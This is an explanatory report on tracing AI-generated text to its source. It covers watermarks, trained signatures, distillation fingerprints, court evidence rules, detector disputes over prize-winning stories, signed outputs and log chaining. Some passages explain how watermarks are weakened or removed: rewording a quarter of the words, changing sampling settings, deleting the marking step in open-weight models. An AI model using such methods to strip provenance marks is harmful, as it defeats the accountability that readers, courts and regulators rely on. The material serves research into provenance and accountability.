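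A company could make its mark more specific by giving each model or customer a separate key, or by coding a short message into the choice of words. Testing more keys makes a false match more likely. If each key has a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000, an investigator who tries 1,000 keys on one text has about a 3% chance of at least one false match. A longer message requires more text to decode, because the same evidence has to distinguish among more possible messages.

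A mark also does not establish who the author was. If Claude translates a person's essay, the translation carries the mark because Claude chooses every word. If Claude only corrects the punctuation, it may make too few changes for the mark to be detectable.

### Limits of watermarks

Short texts offer too few word choices to produce a clear signal. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice on marking AI content, said the drafters discussed a threshold with major providers and set it at 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Even at that length, OpenAI's detector catches only about 80% of marked passages when it is set to flag 1% of unmarked ones, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026).

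The watermark is even harder to detect in predictable text. Suppose that only two tokens are plausible at each step, one green and one red, and that δ is 2. If they are equally likely before δ is added, the model will choose the green one 88% of the time, and about 28 tokens will give an expected z of 4. If one token has a probability of 99%, the model will nearly always choose it, whichever list it is on. The green share then averages only 53.4%, and reaching the same z takes about 3,450 tokens. This is why factual statements and computer code carry little of the watermark.

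Rewriting removes the signal faster than the number of changed words suggests, because each token's list depends on the tokens before it. If someone replaces a random quarter of the tokens, a token and its predecessor both remain in 56% of cases (0.75²). The 30 extra green tokens in the earlier example would shrink to about 17, and z would fall from 4.2 to 2.4. If the lists depended on the previous three tokens, as in some of Bahri and Wieting's tests, z would fall to 1.3. A strongly marked text can remain detectable after such editing, since the average text in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiment would still have a z of about 4.7.

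OpenAI's detection rate for marked text falls from 80% to 17% after a quarter of the words change. A positive result on an edited text is still fairly strong evidence that it was marked, since edited marked text tests positive 17 times as often as unmarked text. A negative result is almost no evidence that the text was unmarked, because 83% of edited marked texts also test negative. OpenAI calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations" in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*.

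Some users can avoid the mark without editing the text. For six of the older Claude models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the temperature or similar settings. With an open-weight model, the mark is usually added by a step in the software that samples the tokens, and anyone who runs the model can delete that step.

A developer can build the mark into the weights instead, but later training may weaken it. *OpenStamp* (2026), which proposes such a mark, notes that after instruction fine-tuning a mark can remain strong in general text but fade in answers to instructions, which are what most people use a chatbot for. No key can detect text from a lab that doesn't mark its output, so someone who wants unmarked text can use one of that lab's models.

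### Whether repetition leaves less room for a mark

A watermark can only be embedded where the model could have chosen a different word, so it may weaken as models grow more repetitive. The formula for the simple tournament supports this for single tokens. If two tokens are equally likely, C is 0.5 and the average score is 0.625. If one has a probability of 99%, C is about 0.98 and the average score is 0.505, barely above chance. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) proves that detectability is limited by how much entropy, or unpredictability, the model leaves, and that each round of a multi-round watermark uses some of it up.

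Bahri and Wieting point out that post-training reduces this entropy. They watermarked answers from instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B and grouped the prompts by how unpredictable the unwatermarked answers were. For the fifth of prompts with the most predictable answers, a test based on the watermark alone was right 75% of the time. Adding a classifier trained to recognise the model's unwatermarked writing raised accuracy to over 95%.

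In this example, a fingerprint helped most where the watermark was weakest. The classifier was trained on both human text and another model's answers, so some of the gain may come from telling machine writing from human writing. If so, that part of the gain would remain even if the models became harder to tell apart.

These results compare prompts, and no published study appears to have applied the same watermark to successive versions of a model and measured whether it weakened. The closest evidence is from *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025), which compares models of different sizes. When models reworded existing texts, the larger ones preserved quality better at a given watermark strength, but only small models could reach the highest strengths. That fits the idea that more capable models leave less room for a watermark, although a larger model isn't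 necessarily a newer one.

A watermark needs only variation in wording, which is possible even when a model gives the same advice every time. Growing repetition, as researchers usually measure it, therefore would not show whether a model can still be watermarked. In Karouzos and colleagues' study of Olmo 3, the Think models' stories became much more alike in meaning while their word sequences became more varied.

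A watermark may even increase repetition. In an early method by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the key and the preceding words completely determine the next token, so the same prompt would always receive the same answer unless the software added fresh randomness. Google found no significant difference in users' ratings when it watermarked part of Gemini's traffic, but users who each see one answer would be unlikely to notice that other people's answers had become more similar.

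### Signatures trained into a model

A watermark in text helps trace a document. A model's owner can instead use an implanted signature to recognise the model behind somebody else's service. Earlier signature methods mostly relied on fixed replies to secret questions. One of them, Instructional Fingerprinting, uses eight such questions. In a recent comparison, it failed on all three models when the service reworded incoming questions before passing them on.

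That comparison comes from *The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a method called PROSE. PROSE hides the signature in how the model organises the last sentence of an answer on one chosen subject, such as school mathematics. The owner writes a private set of templates, each describing relations between ideas, for example between a calculation and its result. Different words and numbers can fill the same template, so the signature can survive a paraphrase.

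Another language model then writes answers that follow the templates, and a parser discards those that don't fit closely enough. The owner fine-tunes the model on the remaining answers, mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones so that the habit stays confined to the chosen subject. To check a suspect service, the owner asks 100 ordinary questions on that subject, and an automated judge counts the answers whose last sentence follows a template. The threshold is

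100 × 0.0295 + √((100/2) × ln 1,000) ≈ 2.95 + 18.58 ≈ 21.5,

which rounds up to 22. The 0.0295 is an upper estimate of how often an unmarked model follows a template by chance. If the estimate holds and the answers are independent, a model without the signature will exceed the threshold at most once in 1,000 tests.

Sun, Chen and colleagues put the signature into three small models and tested each under 19 conditions, including different system prompts, quantisation, pruning and translation of the answers into another language and back. PROSE recognised the model in all 57 combinations. In a separate test, the signature also persisted through four kinds of further fine-tuning. In one model, it appeared in 98 of 100 answers in its subject, mathematics, and in none of 500 answers on five other benchmarks.

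The evidence against false positives is thinner. None of the three models without the signature tested positive, but a sample that small is compatible with a true false positive rate as high as 63%. The theoretical guarantee is much stricter, but it depends on the 0.0295 applying to the suspected model. A keyed watermark's chance rate follows from the key, whereas PROSE's depends on how other models end their answers, so an unrelated model that favoured the same kind of conclusion could exceed the threshold. Owners would need to recheck the estimate as models change.

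The signature also survives distillation, in which a new model is trained on the marked model's answers. When the researchers trained a model on 1,000 such answers, only 50 of which were about mathematics, 57 of its 100 test answers showed the signature. None of the five rival methods survived distillation. The signature's persistence is useful to an owner who suspects distillation, but a positive result can't show whether the suspect model was built from the marked model's weights or only trained on its answers. Sun, Chen and colleagues also assume that the copier doesn't know the templates. Someone who worked them out could filter out the behaviour or remove it by retraining.

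### Marking answers so that a student reveals its teacher

A text watermark can also pass to a student model, because a model trained on text with more green tokens than chance would produce learns to favour them slightly. In *TextSeal* (2026), students trained on watermarked solutions to mathematics problems improved about as much as students trained on unmarked ones, so watermarked data can be about as useful to someone copying the model.

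The inherited signal is usually faint. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, try to strengthen it by choosing tokens according to what a student is likely to learn from them. Despite its name, the method is a form of green-list watermark. The teacher's owner doesn't know which student a copier will use, so a small proxy model stands in for it. If the proxy gives token t a probability of q_t, and the green tokens have a total probability of L, the owner adds a multiple of

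Δ_t = q_t × (1 − L) if t is green, or Δ_t = −q_t × L if t is red,

to the teacher's score for that token.

Suppose the proxy gives "so" a probability of 0.6, "thus" 0.3 and "hence" 0.1, and that "so" and "hence" are green. L is then 0.7, and the adjustments are 0.18 for "so", −0.21 for "thus" and 0.03 for "hence". An ordinary green-list mark would raise "so" and "hence" equally. This method mainly raises "so", which the student is much more likely to pick up. It does little to promote unlikely words, which would lower the teacher's quality.

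To test a suspect, the owner gives it n passages and measures the average probability, g, that its next token is green. If the suspect never learned from marked text, g should be close to γ. A cautious p-value is

p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²).

With γ = 0.5 and 1,000 passages, an average of 0.55 gives p ≈ 0.007. An average of 0.51 would need 25,000 passages to give the same p-value. The owner can test a closed service by sampling its next tokens, although that takes more queries than reading the probabilities directly.

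Xu and colleagues compared their mark with the ordinary green list on school mathematics problems, at the same teacher accuracy. Their mark gave a p-value of 0.01, and the green list gave 0.09. Their mark also worked better on dialogue and coding, and when the student came from a different family than the proxy. A p-value of 0.01 is still weak support for a public accusation, since one in 100 innocent models would score that low by chance. A stronger mark gives a lower p-value but makes the teacher less accurate.

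An owner might therefore mark only the answers to queries that look like distillation, so the student may train on a mixture of marked and unmarked answers. The signal weakened as the share of marked answers fell, and neither method worked well when that share was very small.

This test doesn't become less reliable as independent models converge, unlike tests that identify a student's teacher by comparing writing habits. A model that was not trained on marked text should not systematically favor one key's green tokens. But a positive result shows only that the suspect model learned from marked text. Companies now mark ordinary chatbot answers, some of which will reach the web, and a developer could train on them without querying the teacher.

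### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market have until the end of the year, according to AI World's *Anthropic starts watermarking Claude's output* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes the code as a voluntary set of practical steps for meeting the Act's requirements. By Anthropic's count, about 190 organisations had signed the code by August.

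The Act requires providers to make certain content detectable as AI-generated or manipulated, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. It doesn't require the mark to name the model or even the company. But a mark that only one company's key can detect identifies that company to anyone with access to the detector.

Whoever publishes AI-generated text has a separate duty to tell readers. According to another law firm, Barnes & Thornburg, this duty generally applies only to text that informs the public on matters of public interest, and it does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper could therefore publish an edited AI article without a visible label, although the hidden mark might remain in the wording.

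California's AI Transparency Act took effect in the same week as the EU rules. It requires a much more detailed hidden disclosure, which must give the provider's name and the system's name and version. However, it covers only images, video and audio, not text.

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, cover text. They require visible labels on many kinds of AI content, and a hidden label in the file's metadata that gives the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. They encourage watermarks in the content itself but don't require them. The hidden label doesn't have to identify the model, and it is lost when someone copies the text out of the file.

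## From a named model to an accountable deployment

An attribution test provides evidence of where a text came from, and the strength of that evidence depends on the test's accuracy and on how common each possible source is. Even a correct result usually identifies only a lab or a model, but someone filing a complaint or lawsuit needs to know which service produced the text and who operated it.

### What a positive result is worth

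Suppose a test attributes to Lab A 98% of the texts that Lab A's models wrote and 2% of all other texts, and that Lab A's models wrote 5% of the texts an investigator might encounter. Out of 10,000 such texts, the test would attribute to Lab A 490 of the 500 that its models wrote and 190 of the other 9,500. A positive result would therefore be right in 490 of 680 cases, or 72%.

Now suppose another 5% of the texts come from Lab B, whose model imitates Lab A's so well that the test attributes 89% of Lab B's texts to Lab A.

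| Source | Texts | Attributed to Lab A |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 500 | 490 |
| Lab B, the imitator | 500 | 445 |
| All others | 9,000 | 180 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,115 |

Only 490 of 1,115 positive results (44%) are now correct, although the test still recognises 98% of Lab A's texts. All the inputs are illustrative. The 98% and 89% resemble rates that *Frontier models need only one text* measured for the largest labs and for two Chinese models often mistaken for Claude, but the 2% and the two 5% shares are invented.

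A positive result multiplies the odds of Lab A over an unrelated source by 98/2, or 49, but the odds of Lab A over Lab B by only 98/89, or about 1.1. Even if the test named Lab A for ten independent texts from one source, which would practically rule out the unrelated sources, Lab A's probability would be only 72% and Lab B's 28%.

Ordinary evidence can matter more than a better classifier, because it changes the starting odds. If a suspect had accounts only with Lab A and one unrelated lab, and used them equally often, a single positive result would be right 98% of the time. In the example with the imitator, a negative result lowers the probability that the text came from Lab A from 5% to about 0.1%, provided nobody has edited the text.

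### What courts ask of such evidence

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party offering expert testimony in a US federal court must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the judge or jury, is based on enough facts, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider, among other things, whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards govern its use, and whether the relevant experts generally accept it. Some state courts still rely mainly on general acceptance.

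Researchers have tested attribution methods extensively, but each error rate applies only to the conditions of the test. ATLAS, for example, was nearly perfect in a closed-set test but much less accurate on new topics and model versions. An expert witness would need results for texts similar to the disputed one in length, genre and date, with any likely imitators among the candidates. General acceptance would be hard to show, since researchers have not settled on a standard method or set of comparison texts.

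These requirements concern the method, so a judge could admit a well-tested classifier even if its positive result was only 44% likely to be right in the case at hand. Whoever decides the case would then need the base rates to weigh that result. Taken alone, a 72% probability exceeds the usual civil standard of "more likely than not" but falls far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

### The status of rules on machine-generated evidence

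Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on a classifier. It is less clear whether the rule applies when a lawyer pastes a disputed text into a chatbot and offers the answer as evidence, with no expert to defend it. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted a new Rule 707 for such cases. It would hold machine output to the same standards as expert testimony.

The rule has stalled. Furman (2026), the committee's chair, reports in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that public comments were mixed and that the committee revised the draft in May 2026 without recommending it. Under the revised version, a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional circumstances, other proof could be enough, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate.

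The note attached to the draft lists what a court would usually consider. Several of its questions would be difficult for someone who had simply asked a chatbot who wrote a text:

- *Validation.* The tests should resemble the case at hand, and the training data should represent the relevant population.
- *Records.* A court would ask whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. A chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next, and its developer may have withdrawn the version that gave the answer.
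- *Independent evaluation.* People other than the developer should have evaluated the system, and the opposing side should have access to it.
- *Explanation.* If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the court should usually exclude it, unless an expert can establish a low error rate. A chatbot can write out reasons for naming a lab, but those reasons may not describe how it arrived at the name.

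In June, the committee that supervises Furman's sent the proposal back for further study, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee then scheduled an October symposium to consider whether the rule was needed, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission from LCJ, a group that represents corporate and defence interests. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. US federal courts therefore still rely on the general rules.

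The committee has also drafted a Rule 901(c) for deepfakes, which defines AI-generated content to include text. A party who called an item fake would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. Furman reports that the committee sees no present need for the rule, partly because few judges have encountered the problem. Only 15 of the 931 judges in the survey the committee relied on had faced a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

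Even if Rule 901(c) were adopted, rulings under it would seldom depend on which model wrote a text. If a manager drafts an email with Claude and then sends it, it is still an authentic email from the manager. The model's identity matters more in disputes about a licence, a contract that forbids AI, or harm that a chatbot caused.

Canada is at a similar stage. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) summarises non-binding guidance that judges should decide claims of fakery on the evidence in the case, without accepting them just because deepfakes exist or dismissing them out of hand. Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has gone further and drafted rules on AI-generated evidence, with the text expected in November, according to *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026).

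Many disputes about AI writing begin in universities, publishing houses and prize committees, where no rules of evidence apply. A court may still review how such a body reached its decision. In January 2026, a New York court refused to dismiss a student's lawsuit against Adelphi University, which had relied on an AI detector to find that the student had plagiarised. The law firm Steptoe's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education* explains that the court found the university's decision without merit because the university had not considered the student's evidence.

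### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize dispute

A literary dispute in 2026 shows that text-based tests and other evidence can conflict. In May, the Commonwealth Foundation named the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir the Caribbean regional winner of its short story prize for "The Serpent in the Grove". Two days later, a writer on X called the story ChatGPT-generated, citing phrases and sentence patterns common in AI writing. Another user ran it through Pangram, a commercial detector, which labelled it 100% AI-generated, according to the company's own account, *AI is writing prize winning fiction*.

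The literary magazine Granta, which published the winning stories but had no part in choosing them, asked Claude about the story. Granta's publisher, Rausing (2026), reported in *Rausing Statement* that Claude said it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". Claude also noted that a few passages did not fit the pattern.

The foundation then reviewed all the regional winners by discussing their creative process with them, examining working drafts, time-stamped documents and notes, and consulting the judges. The Commonwealth Foundation's *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* states that the foundation was satisfied that no AI had been used to write the winning stories. This cleared Nazir, and Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) reported on 30 June that he had won the overall prize. Granta ended its partnership with the prize during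 the dispute, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026).

*Frontier models need only one text* cites the case and argues that Granta's method was only a few months too early, because newer models detect AI text about as well as specialised detectors do. Of 9,687 documents known to be human-written, Pangram 4.1 wrongly flagged none as AI-generated and Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged one. These results are impressive, but one of the researchers works for Pangram, so they are not a fully independent evaluation of Pangram's detector.

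Such a low error rate may not apply to a disputed story. People tested Nazir's story because its style had already struck them as machine-like, and a detector that relies on similar features will make more mistakes on human stories that have them than on human writing in general. The error rate can also rise on newer material. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram classified as human, though some of the flagged articles may have been AI-written.

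The number of texts matters too. The prize received 7,806 entries. If people had written all of them, a detector with an error rate of 0.01% would wrongly flag about one, and a detector with an error rate of 0.5% would flag about 39.

The claim that ChatGPT in particular had written the story had even less support. Pangram's label does not identify which model wrote a text, and the stylistic features readers cited are not unique to ChatGPT.

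A similar dispute followed in October, when The Atlantic reported that Pangram had flagged nearly all of "The Blue Fighter", the story for which the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing. The organisers cleared Kundizeza after conducting interviews and analysing the metadata in his drafts (Mutsaka, 2026, *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*). They will now require AI declarations from shortlisted writers and the publishers who submit stories. In both cases, the organisers relied on records of how the story was written, which a test of the finished text could not have supplied.

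### Why a model's name does not identify a deployment

Knowing for certain which model wrote a text does not identify the deployment that produced it, because many operators run the same model. If a text has a 98% chance of having come from a particular model, and 200 services use that model equally often, the probability that any given one of them produced the text is 0.98/200, or about 0.5%.

The text rarely shows which service produced it. Two services with different system prompts may give the same answer to an ordinary question, and a user can ask one service for a tone that another's operator has built in. Sampling settings leave very little trace in a single text, and earlier messages in a conversation can change a model's style. An investigator can query a suspected service to test which model it runs, but the 199 other services would match too, so a match shows only that the service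 could have produced the text.

Responsibility often depends on these missing details. Suppose a chatbot's answer contains a false accusation against a named person. The user may have asked for it, the operator's system prompt may have encouraged it, a search tool may have supplied a web page containing it, or the model may have invented it. The wording could be the same in every case, but different people would be to blame. Telling these cases apart requires a record of what went into the model.

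Several companies may each hold part of that record. A customer's request can pass from an app to a relay, then to a cloud provider and then to the model. The app's operator knows the customer, while the company running the model may see only the relay's account.

### Searching a provider's stored outputs

A provider that stores its model's answers can search them for a disputed text. A match can reveal the account, time, system prompt and request, so it can identify a deployment far more precisely than any test of style.

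The simplest search compares hashes. A hash function turns a text into a short string, and changing even a comma produces a different string. The provider can store the hashes without keeping the texts, but can then find only exact copies. To find edited text, the provider has to keep the answers or their embeddings and look for the closest one. Krishna, Song and colleagues tried this in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text* (2023) with a database of 15 million outputs. Their search found between 80% and 97% of paraphrased outputs while wrongly matching 1% of human-written texts.

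Larger databases produce more accidental matches. If an unrelated text has a one in 10 billion chance of matching any particular stored answer, and the matches are independent, its chance of matching at least one of a billion answers is

1 − (1 − 10⁻¹⁰)^1,000,000,000 ≈ 9.5%.

Searching only the 2,000 answers given to one suspect's account would reduce that chance to one in 5 million. As models become more similar, accidental matches become more likely, especially when the search compares meanings. Another company's model may have given nearly the same advice to someone who asked the same question. A long run of identical words is much stronger evidence than a high embedding similarity.

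The provider has to cooperate or receive a court order, and if the account belongs to another company, that company has to identify its customer. This creates a serious privacy problem, because the provider must keep many people's conversations in case one matters later. In May 2025, a US judge hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had chosen to delete. That duty ended in September 2025. A search open to the public would also let anyone submit a guess at somebody's private conversation and see whether it matched. Narrow searches supervised by a court reduce both problems.

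Finding no match in a provider's database proves little unless the provider stores all the text its models generate, and some business customers have contracts under which their text isn't kept. If someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no provider receives the text, so there is no database to search.

### Signed outputs and metadata

An operator can instead attach a signed record to each answer. The operator hashes the answer together with details such as the model version, the service and the time, then signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key's holder signed the record and that nobody has changed the answer or the details since.

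The record can also commit the operator to its system prompt without making the prompt public. The operator adds a random number to the prompt, hashes the two together and includes the hash in the signed record. In a dispute, the operator reveals the prompt and the number, and an investigator checks that they produce the same hash. Without the random number, an outsider could guess likely prompts and check each one against the hash.

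A signature identifies a deployment much more reliably than a fingerprint or a watermark, but only while it stays with the text. Copying an answer from a chat window into an email normally drops the signature, and correcting one word makes it invalid. A missing signature is therefore no evidence that a person wrote the text. A valid signature proves who signed the text, but not that the stated model wrote it, because a dishonest operator can sign a false statement.

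Operators have to issue the signatures, and apps and websites have to preserve them. How much privacy users lose depends on what the record contains. A name would identify the user behind every shared answer, whereas a random reference number means nothing to readers but lets the operator look up the account if a court orders it. China's hidden labels already include a reference number. Someone who runs an open-weight model privately can leave out the signature or sign with a new key that can't be traced to anyone.

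### Proving which model ran

A customer or regulator may want proof that an operator used the model named in its records. Testing the service's answers can provide statistical evidence, but two other approaches check the computation itself.

In hardware attestation, a chip with a protected area computes a hash of the software and weights loaded into it and signs the result with a key the manufacturer built in. A verifier compares that hash with one the model's developer has published. This adds little overhead to running a model, but the verifier has to trust the manufacturer and the security of the chip. Any change to the weights changes the hash, so a quantised or fine-tuned copy needs its own published hash.

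A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in the chip. The operator first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which fixes them without revealing them. The operator can then prove, for each answer, that those weights produced it from a given input. These proofs take a lot of computation. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports needing up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. That may be acceptable for an occasional audit, but not for every message in a live chat.

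Both methods need the operator's cooperation, and attestation also needs the chipmaker's. They can protect privacy fairly well, because a zero-knowledge proof can hide the weights and, if necessary, the prompt. A simpler audit, in which an inspector reruns a stored request on a trusted copy, lets the inspector see the request. The operator must also have recorded the random numbers used to sample the original answer, and even then small differences between chips can change the result.

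None of these methods identifies the user, and a signature or a log has to link the proof to the disputed text. Open-weight models are technically the easiest to check, since anyone can compute the hash of a published file. But a private user has no reason to produce a proof, and nobody can generate one afterwards from the text alone.

### Identifiers for AI agents

AI agents browse websites, send messages and buy things, so the people and companies they deal with need to know whom to contact when something goes wrong. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance of a system, such as one chat session, an identifier linked to information about that instance. Two agents running the same model would then have different identifiers.

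An agent could sign each request it sends to a website. The website would check the signature against a public register that lists the operator and a contact for reporting problems. This works like a vehicle's number plate, which lets a witness report a car without learning the driver's name. The operator would still need its own records to connect a signed request to a user and to the instructions the agent received.

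Operators, registers and websites would all have to take part. If an agent used the same identifier everywhere, websites could combine their records and track its user across the internet. Giving the agent a different identifier on each site would prevent this, as long as the register kept the links between the identifiers confidential.

Someone running an open-weight model can build an agent that carries no identifier or imitates an ordinary browser. Websites could refuse unidentified agents, but they would first have to tell those agents apart from people. Identifiers are therefore most useful where access depends on them, as with payments or business accounts. They do not help identify the agent that wrote an essay or anonymous post once someone has copied the text elsewhere.

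### Legal duties to keep logs

These records are more useful if the law requires operators to keep them. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit decisions and policing, to be able to record events automatically. Providers and the organisations that use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them.

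The Act's logging duty would not settle most disputes about authorship. Ordinary chatbots and writing tools are generally not high-risk, and a log of events need not contain every prompt and answer. Keeping logs for six months may also not be long enough if a dispute begins a year after publication.

An operator that keeps its own logs could alter them before handing them over. To make that detectable, it can chain the entries together. If eᵢ is an entry and H is a hash function, the operator calculates

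hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ),

so that each hash depends on the one before it. It then deposits the latest hash with an outside party at regular intervals. Changing an old entry would change every later hash, and the result would no longer match the deposited ones. The outside party sees only hashes, so this adds almost nothing to the privacy cost. It does not prevent an operator from leaving an event out in the first place.

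Logging requires the operator to cooperate, and usually a regulator or court that can demand the records. The main privacy risk is that the logs accumulate personal information that thieves, employers or governments may later want. Operators can reduce this risk by encrypting the logs, restricting who may search them and deleting them on a fixed date, although deletion also removes possible evidence.

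The Act requires a business that runs an open-weight model in a high-risk system to keep logs, but a person who runs one at home has no such duty because the Act's obligations on organisations that use AI do not cover personal, non-professional use. Businesses that rent computers to run these models also leave billing records with the hosting company, which normally show who rented the machine and when, but not what the model wrote. For a model on a private computer, investigators have to look for ordinary evidence, such as the model file, saved chat history, the account that posted the text and earlier drafts.
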